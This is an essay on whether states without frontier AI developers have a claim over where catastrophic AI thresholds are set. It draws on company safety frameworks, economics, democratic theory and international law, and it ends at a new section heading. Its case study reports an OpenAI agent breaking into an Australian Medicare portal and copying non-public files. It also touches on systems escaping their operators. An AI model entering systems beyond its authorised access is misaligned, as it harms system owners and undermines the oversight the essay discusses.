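# The claims of countries without frontier AI over where catastrophic AI thresholds fall

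## Who sets catastrophic AI thresholds today

A catastrophic AI threshold is the level of danger at which an AI system's developer must add safeguards or stop work on it. The dangers include engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, and systems that escape their operators' control. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, set nearly all of these thresholds today, and a few governments have attached legal duties to them. Most countries have no such company and little or no formal part in the decision, although a pandemic or a runaway cyberattack would reach them too.

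### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 as examples. Two years later, GPT-4 no longer qualifies, and a current example is GPT-6 Astra, made by the American company OpenAI.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI system that triggers specified safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one at the point where a model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical weapon. Under the framework, OpenAI must have protections against misuse in place before it releases such a model.

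A risk threshold is the highest combination of probability and severity of harm that someone will accept. Older industries express theirs as numbers. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI has no real equivalent. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no probability to it.

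A red line prohibits a use or behaviour of AI, whatever its benefits. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does not allow customers to use them for domestic surveillance or autonomous killing. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the US Defense Secretary gave the company a February 2026 deadline to relax its usage policies.

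Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk is tolerable (the risk threshold), then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level and set its capability thresholds there. Because nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, they recommend relying mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions. Setting a risk threshold is more a value judgement than a technical one, since someone has to weigh possible harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of precautions should count, and settle how to handle uncertainty. They therefore regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. In 2024 they found that companies had mostly written capability thresholds without basing them on a clear limit on risk.

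### How a company threshold works

Anthropic's February 2026 announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the principle as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, stricter safeguards apply. OpenAI has two such levels in each of three fields (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI). "High" covers abilities that significantly amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers abilities that open an unprecedented route. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach "Critical", which it did in cybersecurity. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates known weapons (CB-1) from new ones (CB-2).

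| Level (biology and chemistry) | What the model could do | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Secures the model during development; adds misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
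| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keeps up filters on dangerous requests, access controls, and security against theft |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a new weapon | Extends protections at least as strong to more uses; sends policy proposals to governments |

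CB-2 is a good example of how a written criterion leads to a safeguard. The criterion concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes, working on a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if it lets that team do without one of the few hundred people in the world who could otherwise guide such a project from design to use.

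An outside summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, lists three kinds of test: automated evaluations, trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task, and "red-teaming", in which specialists try to draw dangerous assistance out of the model. A company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then determines whether the model has crossed a threshold. The finding for Claude Mythos 5.1 was that it had not crossed CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, traces most of that finding to sessions in which the model failed to offer strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. People have to judge how good the model's advice was, and other competent people might judge it differently.

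A finding that a model has crossed a threshold triggers the safeguards. According to *CB Threat Models*, another outside summary, Anthropic judged that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had likely crossed the CB-1 threshold. The third row of the table lists the protections for models at that level. For CB-2, Anthropic also recommends measures for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced thieves, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

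The companies that apply these thresholds can also rewrite them. Anthropic (2026) states on its policy page that it revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. The old threshold covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one covers models that can replace world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic calls this a clarification. It may be one, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, and no outside body had to agree to it.

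At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi reads Anthropic's policy as giving executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) veto points over large advances in capability. The Trust can also request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Zvi concludes that everything depends on trust, because Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

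On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared one of its thresholds met, but Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found too little published forecasting evidence for a reader to assess the decision. The threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic counts it as met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In August, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view. Anthropic based its November declaration on what it expected from future models. The declaration appeared in an amendment to the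 company's share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement, so a foreign government would have had to follow American securities filings to learn of it.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and governments issued a parallel statement. *AI risk thresholds*, a paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, recounts that the companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Their commitments allowed them to define thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

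The promise has had some success on paper. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun their frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta has since written one, as has G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes G42's framework as stepping up scrutiny when a model crosses defined thresholds. But the companies' frameworks do not set a common threshold. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 both deal with new biological weapons, yet they assume different users and prescribe different responses, and a model could plausibly cross one and stay below the other.

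If a risk is "intolerable", a company that cannot reduce it should presumably stop. The Indian Express reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to do so in every case, and would no longer halt a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Zvi considers this a broken promise on which people had relied, and expects it to make coordination between companies and governments harder. Both views can be right. Anthropic's argument is serious, but it also implies that a voluntary threshold is only as firm as the least careful competitor allows. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion, writing that third parties should ideally govern all relevant developers, with countries harmonising their rules.

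OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, announced that the company would also revise its framework. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would commit to not crossing until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal.

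### Governments whose rules reach these limits

The European Union has gone furthest in setting thresholds. Its AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and puts stricter duties on the provider. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk, but useful as a first filter because anyone can measure it early. Countries without a frontier company, such as Portugal and Latvia, share in making EU law, so they already have some say over one set of limits.

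In the United States, the binding rules come from individual states. California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and New York's RAISE Act requires notification within about 72 hours. Both laws also use company safety frameworks, as Zvi notes, and these largely let each company decide where its thresholds fall. Under a presidential order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. According to GCSP, the order rejects mandatory licensing.

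China works through technical standards. A framework from its standards committee TC260 has a separate tier for advanced systems, at around 10²⁶ training operations, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. The figures in the European and Chinese rules measure the size of a training run. Officials in Brussels and Beijing, like AI companies in San Francisco, still have to judge how large a chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

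### Which states are non-developer states

A non-developer state is one in whose territory no company builds AI at the frontier. The term covers rich and poor states alike, including Norway and Malawi, and partly overlaps with two others common in diplomacy. Middle powers are states other than the United States and China with real economic or diplomatic weight, such as Canada, India, South Korea or Brazil. The Global South consists of the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, which often act as a group at the United Nations.

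A few countries are hard to classify, the United Kingdom most of all. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and builds frontier models partly there, so Britain technically meets the definition of a developer state. But Alphabet, the company's American parent, has the final say over its models. France's Mistral and South Korea's Naver and Samsung train their own general-purpose models, though the strongest systems come from American and Chinese companies. The decree under South Korea's AI Framework Act uses roughly 10²⁶ operations as a reference point, alongside a system's abilities and social impact, so the country has rules for frontier systems whether or not a Korean company builds one. G42, a company in the UAE, has written thresholds, but this does not make it a frontier developer.

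France, South Korea and the UAE count as non-developers for now, but one successful model could change that for any of them. Unlike Malawi, they also have something to lose from strict limits, which might one day constrain their own companies.

Nearly all other countries have few ways to influence the companies' decisions. When OpenAI assesses which abilities could cause severe harm, it takes feedback, where appropriate, from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and "the U.S. government and its partners". The Kenyan or Brazilian government might count as a partner if the U.S. government chose to treat it as one. What part do such states have in setting the thresholds, and what part could they claim?

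## The arguments from externality, consent and the duty not to harm other states

Non-developer states can draw on economics, democratic theory or international law to claim a part in these decisions, but the three support different conclusions. The economic argument supports stricter thresholds, but only while other countries stand to lose more from riskier AI than they gain. The argument from consent supports giving nearly everyone a say, but not a veto. International law entitles endangered states to information and consultation, though it is uncertain how well it applies to AI.

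### Externality

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. According to the externality argument, a developer's state receives much of the gain from a looser threshold (profits, tax revenue, military advantage), while a catastrophe would harm the whole world. A state that decides alone gives weight mainly to its own people, so it will permit more risk than is best for the world.

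A small model shows how this works. Its figures are illustrative and measure nothing real. Let x be the level of risk that the developer's state permits, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each further step up the scale brings that state a benefit of 100 − x, so the early steps are worth a lot and the last ones almost nothing. Each step also adds 80 to the expected harm to the world, of which the developer's state bears a share s = 0.2, or 16. The state raises x until the next step would cost it as much as it gains:

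100 − x = 0.2 × 80 = 16, so x = 84.

Someone who counted the whole world's harm would stop much earlier:

100 − x = 80, so x = 20.

The developer's state gains 2,048 units by moving from 20 to 84, while the others lose 4,096. The others could therefore pay it to stay at 20, and everyone would be better off. The gap widens as the state's share of the harm shrinks. A state that bore only 5% of the harm would pick 96.

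The model so far leaves out what other countries gain from AI. Suppose each step also brings them a benefit e, perhaps through better medicines or cheaper tutoring. The best level for the world is then x = 20 + e. When e = 64, the benefit of each step to other countries equals the harm it does them (80% of 80), so the best level is 84, which is also what the developer's state picks on its own. If e is above 64, the developer's state is too cautious, and other countries have reason to ask for looser thresholds.

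Nobody has measured e for frontier models, and it surely differs between countries. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that only 27% of people in low-income countries have access to the internet. Most people there would gain little from a more capable model in the near term, but a pandemic would still reach them. India or South Korea could gain a great deal from such a model. States would therefore have different preferences, which is one reason a vote among them need not produce strict limits.

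Another reply is that a catastrophe would kill the developer's own citizens too, so national self-interest is enough reason to prevent it. Shulman and Thornley supply the best numbers for this argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. They estimate that a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost under $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount heavily because the benefit may come only at the end of the decade. The benefit is still worth $646 billion, which exceeds the cost of the package even if the government counts no foreign lives.

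The package consists mostly of spending on things like vaccines and safety research, so it does not test thresholds directly, but it suggests that self-interest alone could justify governments doing much more than they do. Shulman and Thornley also find that if a measure with the same effect cost $1 trillion, the United States could not justify it alone, though a coalition that split the bill could. On their assumptions, the measure would save about 5 million lives worldwide, fewer than 4% of them American. A government that counts only its own citizens will therefore reject many precautions that are well worth their cost to humanity.

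Competition weakens self-interest further. Shulman and Thornley describe a winner's curse in which, other things being equal, whoever most underestimates the danger is most likely to deploy. Companies rather than governments set most of the thresholds, and a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its s is presumably much smaller than its country's.

The model also assumes that each step adds the same finite harm. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) rejects this sort of calculation for "ruin", meaning destruction from which a system cannot recover. It argues that harm that lasts forever is infinite, so any probability of it above zero outweighs every possible gain. Human extinction would certainly qualify as ruin. But the argument is of limited help to non-developer states, because a fifth of an infinite harm is also infinite.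 The developer's state would have the same reason as every other state to permit no risk, which removes the externality and leaves an argument for prohibition regardless of who decides.

Finite figures have their own problems. The American judge Richard Posner put a price on human extinction to judge whether a particle accelerator, the RHIC, was worth a tiny risk of destroying the planet. As *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts, he took $50,000 per life, which gave $300 trillion, and doubled that total as a "crude adjustment" for future generations. The accelerator came out at a net loss of $100 million. *The Black Hole Case* considers the analysis fragile, understandably, since the lowest value of a life in Shulman and Thornley is 140 times Posner's. Both figures rest on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, which depends on how much money they have, so the Malawian government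 would have good reason to ask whose willingness to pay went into the calculation.

Even where the externality argument holds, it shows only how much risk is best and leaves open who should decide. A developer's state could count foreign harm itself. Shulman and Thornley note that under President Biden, the official American estimate of the harm from carbon dioxide emissions included harm to people abroad. But a later administration can stop counting that harm, so other states that want their losses to count permanently need some part in the decision.

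### Consent

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) states the democratic idea that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. On this view, people in countries without frontier AI should have a say in where catastrophic AI thresholds fall if that decision affects them.

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. A decision on catastrophic thresholds affects everyone, since a catastrophe could kill people anywhere.
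3. Most people outside the developers' states have no say in it.
4. Those states and their companies therefore owe them one.

Many theories of democracy reject the first premise. As Fung and Gray describe, they presume a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory, usually a sovereign state. The rival principle that fits this assumption gives a say only to people who have to obey a decision. Under it, Kenyans have no claim over an American threshold, because they don't have to obey it.

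The rival principle explains why a country's neighbours may not vote on its taxes, but it is poorly suited to dangers that cross borders. A Kenyan can ignore an American threshold and still die in the pandemic that follows from it, and Kenya's parliament cannot stop the virus by passing a law. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, describes people without a say as likely to be subject to forces over which they have little or no control, which is also a kind of subjection. Oddly, the rival principle also seems to give Americans a better claim to a say in European AI law than Kenyans have to one in American thresholds, because American companies that sell in the European Union have to obey its AI Act.

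A harder problem for the all-affected principle is where to stop. Whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, and the outcome depends on who takes part. The political theorist Robert Goodin argues that the only way to avoid this circularity is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, and his *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* is the standard statement of this expansive reading. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that no other reading is coherent, but objects that this one includes everyone in every decision, so the principle can no longer serve its purpose of setting the boundaries of the group that decides.

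This matters much less for catastrophic thresholds, because the decision affects everyone and the principle does not have to exclude anybody. A narrower version of the principle also helps. *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* ties inclusion to people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination, and staying alive is presumably a condition of both. A Brazilian who might die in a pandemic therefore has an essential interest at stake, while a Brazilian firm that wants a cheaper chatbot does not.

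A right to take part need not be a right to an equal vote. In *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, Angell and Huseby argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how strongly the decision affects her. The votes of people in countries with few hospital beds might count for more than those of the Swiss, because a pandemic would hit them harder. Angell and Huseby reject a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca that would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they choose, so that Malawians could use all of theirs on decisions about AI. Neither scheme resembles the UN General Assembly, where Malawi and India have one vote each.

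People who already have a vote tend to guard it. Goodin recalls in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that after middle-class Britons won the vote in 1832, they wanted to conserve institutions they had once attacked. If a few middle powers gained seats beside the United States and China, they might well guard those seats against the countries still without one.

The word "consent" suggests something stronger than a vote. A surgeon needs permission from the patient being operated on, and a majority of the other patients cannot give it. If exposing people to a risk of death without their agreement wrongs them, then one person in Norway could stop GPT-6 Astra by objecting. But giving everyone at risk a veto would forbid almost everything. For example, a single pedestrian could stop all traffic, including ambulances.

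One way to avoid this result is to ask whether the risk is part of a fair exchange. A pedestrian can accept some danger from drivers because she also travels by car, eats food that came by lorry and lives under the same traffic rules. Frontier AI currently does poorly on this test, because no Malawian company exposes Americans to a comparable danger, Malawi has no say in the rules, and its share of the benefits is small. Cheap access to the models would increase that share but would not give Malawi a say in the rules.

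Another approach considers each person's prospects in advance. A mass vaccination may be acceptable even though rare reactions will almost certainly kill a few people, because it lowers everyone's overall risk of death. On this view, frontier AI is permissible if it improves each person's prospects on balance, abroad as well as at home. But people would share the risk of a global catastrophe, whereas each person's risk from a vaccine is separate. If 8 billion people each run a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, about 8,000 of them will die. If they all share a single one-in-a-million risk, most probably nobody will die, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone will. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but the shared disaster would leave nobody to compensate the victims or tighten the rules.

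The size of the risk also matters. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which deals with the same accelerator as Posner, considers a limit far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year and says that this may be too strict once benefits count. Estimates of the risk from AI are far higher. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century. If that risk is spread evenly over the decades and, as they assume, a catastrophe kills at least five people in nine, each person's risk of dying is about one in 1,700 per year, roughly six times the British limit for nuclear plants. The comparison is rough, since Ord's figure covers all AI and the British one a single plant, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of those they use. Still, even a tenth of Ord's figure would be far above the level that British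 nuclear regulators consider broadly acceptable.

If a veto for each person is too much and silence is too little, the claim has to be for something in between. "A say" can mean several things:

| Right | What another state can do | What the developer's state can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn of the risk and read the assessment | Decide without waiting for a reply |
| Consultation (a voice) | Object, propose other limits and expect a serious answer | Go ahead regardless |
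| Vote | Help to outvote a looser threshold | Go ahead if it has enough votes |
| Veto | Block a looser threshold alone | Nothing, unless the other state agrees |

Consultation may be enough for the all-affected principle as Fung and Gray word it, because a state with a good argument can influence a decision without a vote. In practice, this depends on whether the developer's state ever changes its position in response. A veto is not always a safeguard, because a consensus rule lets any single state block a decision, and a government that prefers loose limits can use it to block strict ones.

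States make the claim, but their people run the risk, which raises the question of whether a government can consent for them. An elected government can at least reply that voters may remove it if it accepts too much danger on their behalf, although few voters anywhere have chosen a government for its AI policy. A government that jails its opponents has no such reply. International law lets both sign treaties, but morally a government needs little authority to demand more precautions for its people and much more to waive their protection, perhaps in return for data centres or cheap access to models. An undemocratic government can therefore credibly object to a risk but can hardly consent to one. Excluding it altogether would be a mistake, because its people would lose what protection its objections could bring them. The same doubt about consent applies to China, one of the two main developer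 states, whose government accepts risks for its own population without competitive elections.

### The duty not to harm other states

The legal argument starts from the no-harm rule, which requires a state to take proper care that activities on its territory do not cause serious harm in other states. Frontier AI development in the United States and China creates a risk of such harm. Both governments therefore owe other states that care, which includes warning and consulting them.

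The rule goes back to a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about ten miles north of the American border, whose sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State. In 1931 a joint commission put the damage at $350,000 and Canada agreed to pay, but the pollution continued. The two governments then turned to three arbitrators, whose awards of 1938 and 1941 appear in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). The arbitrators held, in a passage quoted by the UN's environment programme (UNEP), that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another. This applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

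Two features of the case favour non-developer states. Canada had to answer for a private company, and the arbitrators set rules for how the smelter would operate in future, so an outside body set limits on a dangerous industry. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration in a 1935 convention. The smelter's fumes had also already done their damage, whereas non-developer states cannot offer the required clear and convincing evidence for a catastrophe that has not happened.

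The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) largely remove that problem, because they deal with the time before any harm. The Commission is the UN body that codifies and develops international law. Its articles expressly cover "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", and the countries need not share a border. They prescribe these steps:

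1. The state where the activity takes place (the "state of origin") requires its own authorisation for the activity and for any major change to it.
2. It bases the decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad.
3. If the assessment shows a significant risk, it notifies the states in danger, passes on the technical information and waits up to six months for their reply.
4. Any of the states may ask for consultations, which have to be genuine. During talks that began because a state had received no notification, the state of origin must, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period if the other state asks.
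5. If the states cannot agree, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must take the others' interests into account.

So the articles provide for information and consultation but give affected states no vote or veto. The Commission deliberately left out a veto because an affected state might act in bad faith and paralyse the talks. The states concerned must also inform the public at risk, including people in other countries, and find out their views, which would be some help to people whose own government never asks them.

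In the consultations, states weigh factors that partly resemble the externality model. For example, they compare the importance of the activity to the state of origin with the potential harm to the other states. They also consider whether the endangered states will contribute to the cost of prevention, although the operator or the state of origin should normally bear it. They look as well at the standard of prevention that an endangered state applies to similar activities at home. France and South Korea could point to their own rules for advanced AI, while a country without such rules would have a weaker argument.

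The articles require states to exercise "due diligence". This is a duty of conduct, so a state that did everything it reasonably could has met it even if harm occurs. The Commission describes it as the care expected of a good government. More dangerous activities require more care, rich states owe more than poor ones, and states have to keep up with technological change. Where a private company runs the activity, the state must set up adequate regulation and apply it. A government cannot excuse itself by pointing to its usual practice. In the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration, Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic matters, but the tribunal objected that a state may have to amend its laws when they are insufficient.

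The United States falls short of this standard. The articles require prior authorisation, but the presidential order of June 2026 rejects mandatory licensing. The order provides 30 days of voluntary early access to the American government alone, whereas the articles would allow foreign governments up to six months to respond. The United States could not easily claim ignorance either, because the test is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, and OpenAI has itself classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity.

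But the articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only to the extent that customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as law, contains the same duties. The UN General Assembly merely "took note" of them, as their former special rapporteur recounts (Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the United Nations page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no convention based on them.

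The best evidence on that point is the International Court of Justice's 2010 judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina, over strong Argentine objections. The Court decided that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to cooperate with Argentina and the joint river commission while it planned the mills. But it found no breach of Uruguay's substantive duties in authorising the larger mill, Orion, which remained in place. *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010) quotes the finding that there was "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence.

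The Court's reasoning is more useful to other states than the outcome. Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, reads the judgment as recognising environmental impact assessment as a duty under international law. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, stresses that the Court linked notifying other states to the customary duty of due diligence. Neither duty depends on a specific treaty about pulp mills or, presumably, about AI. But Uruguay's specific duties to cooperate came from a 1975 treaty with Argentina. The Court also observed that general international law does not specify what an impact assessment must contain, so an American official could argue that the safety report a company publishes with a new model is enough.

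The main obstacle to applying the 2001 articles to AI is that they cover only harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission chose these words to exclude harm from monetary and economic policy, and it gives the example of a weapons stockpile. The risk that the weapons will explode by accident counts, but the risk that a government will use them in a war does not, because stockpiling does not entail their use. A terrorist making a virus with a model's help looks more like the wartime use, so the articles may well exclude misuse, which is the danger that most of the biological thresholds address. A system that escapes its operators and shuts down a power grid looks more like the accidental explosion, although a defendant would reply that software has no explosive properties.

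The older *Corfu Channel* judgment avoids this obstacle. The case arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the Court held that a state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. It based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity". Neither principle depends on the technology involved. The Court returned to the duty to prevent harm in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, a danger that, like that from AI, comes from many private companies and reaches every country.

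The articles let a state withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, which would surely cover a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the details of dangerous tests. But the state must still share as much as it can, for example a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. That would include the fact that a model has crossed a threshold. So the US government would have to tell other governments directly about a declaration like the one Anthropic made in November 2026.

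Enforcement is harder. Canada had agreed to arbitrate, and the 1975 treaty allowed Argentina to take Uruguay to court. But neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes in general, so another state could sue them there only with their consent or under a treaty that provides for it.

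## Two incidents of 2026: an AI agent in an Australian government system, and a US order that cut off foreign users

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its two most capable models. Six days later, an agent from OpenAI, another American company, broke into an Australian government website. Neither incident was close to a catastrophe, but they show how other states find out about such events and what they can do afterwards.

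### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, for example by searching websites and running code. OpenAI had set one to research medical spending, which led it to a site with statistics on Medicare, the Australian public health insurance scheme run by the agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian body, then entered the Medicare portal without permission and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the agent copied unpublished health statistics and internal files.

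Australian systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI informed the government, which told the public two weeks later.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
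| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement becomes public | 97 |

Most of these dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Infobae dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, perhaps only because of the time difference.

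For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and it found out only through a review of billions of past runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because the company knew of a weakness in a foreign government's system and did not tell that government, so the portal stayed online with the flaw in it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a machine-compiled digest of other outlets' reports, adds that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notice arrived.

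The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an address where the public reports security flaws, and staff there found the email almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Information Age reports that by then officials were worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Australia has an AI safety institute and a cyber operations centre that works around the clock. A poorer state with neither might have taken much longer to act on the same email.

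Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the government's review found no access to sensitive personal data, and OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Albanese called the incident "minor" for privacy. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published only the review's 18 recommendations, so the public has to rely on ministers for the finding on personal data. Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered, also helped conduct the review. Still, the finding is plausible, because the portal held statistics rather than patient files. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* says the information the agent took has since become public.

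In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in unexpected ways. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales state government about another improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 29 days, but the alarm did not keep the agent out.

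Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Anthropic began the search after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The Australian government has no obvious way to verify such a search. Both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that for now they decide whether to tell anyone, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. The no-harm rule would make the US government responsible for warning Australia, but the warning came from a company that considered it voluntary.

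Officials took the portal offline and moved its data somewhere more secure, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 29 September. It will not face criminal penalties, and it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. HeadTopics reports that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

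The legal remedy is more ambitious but mostly still a plan. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies. Bot Mutiny lists six duties that the government is considering for them:

- keep up security controls through all stages of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
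- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

The review was more tentative than the announcement. It advised the government to "consider" compulsory reporting with deadlines, and to explore a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The government had hoped to introduce a bill before the end of 2026 and now plans to do so in 2027.

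If the bill passes, Australia's regulator could demand information, test models and punish companies that operate in Australia. The first duty would cover systems still in training, like the agent that entered the portal. But none of the six duties specifies how dangerous a model may become before its developer has to stop. Later Australian standards might set that limit. Until they do, OpenAI could still choose its own thresholds, though it would have to publish them.

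### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

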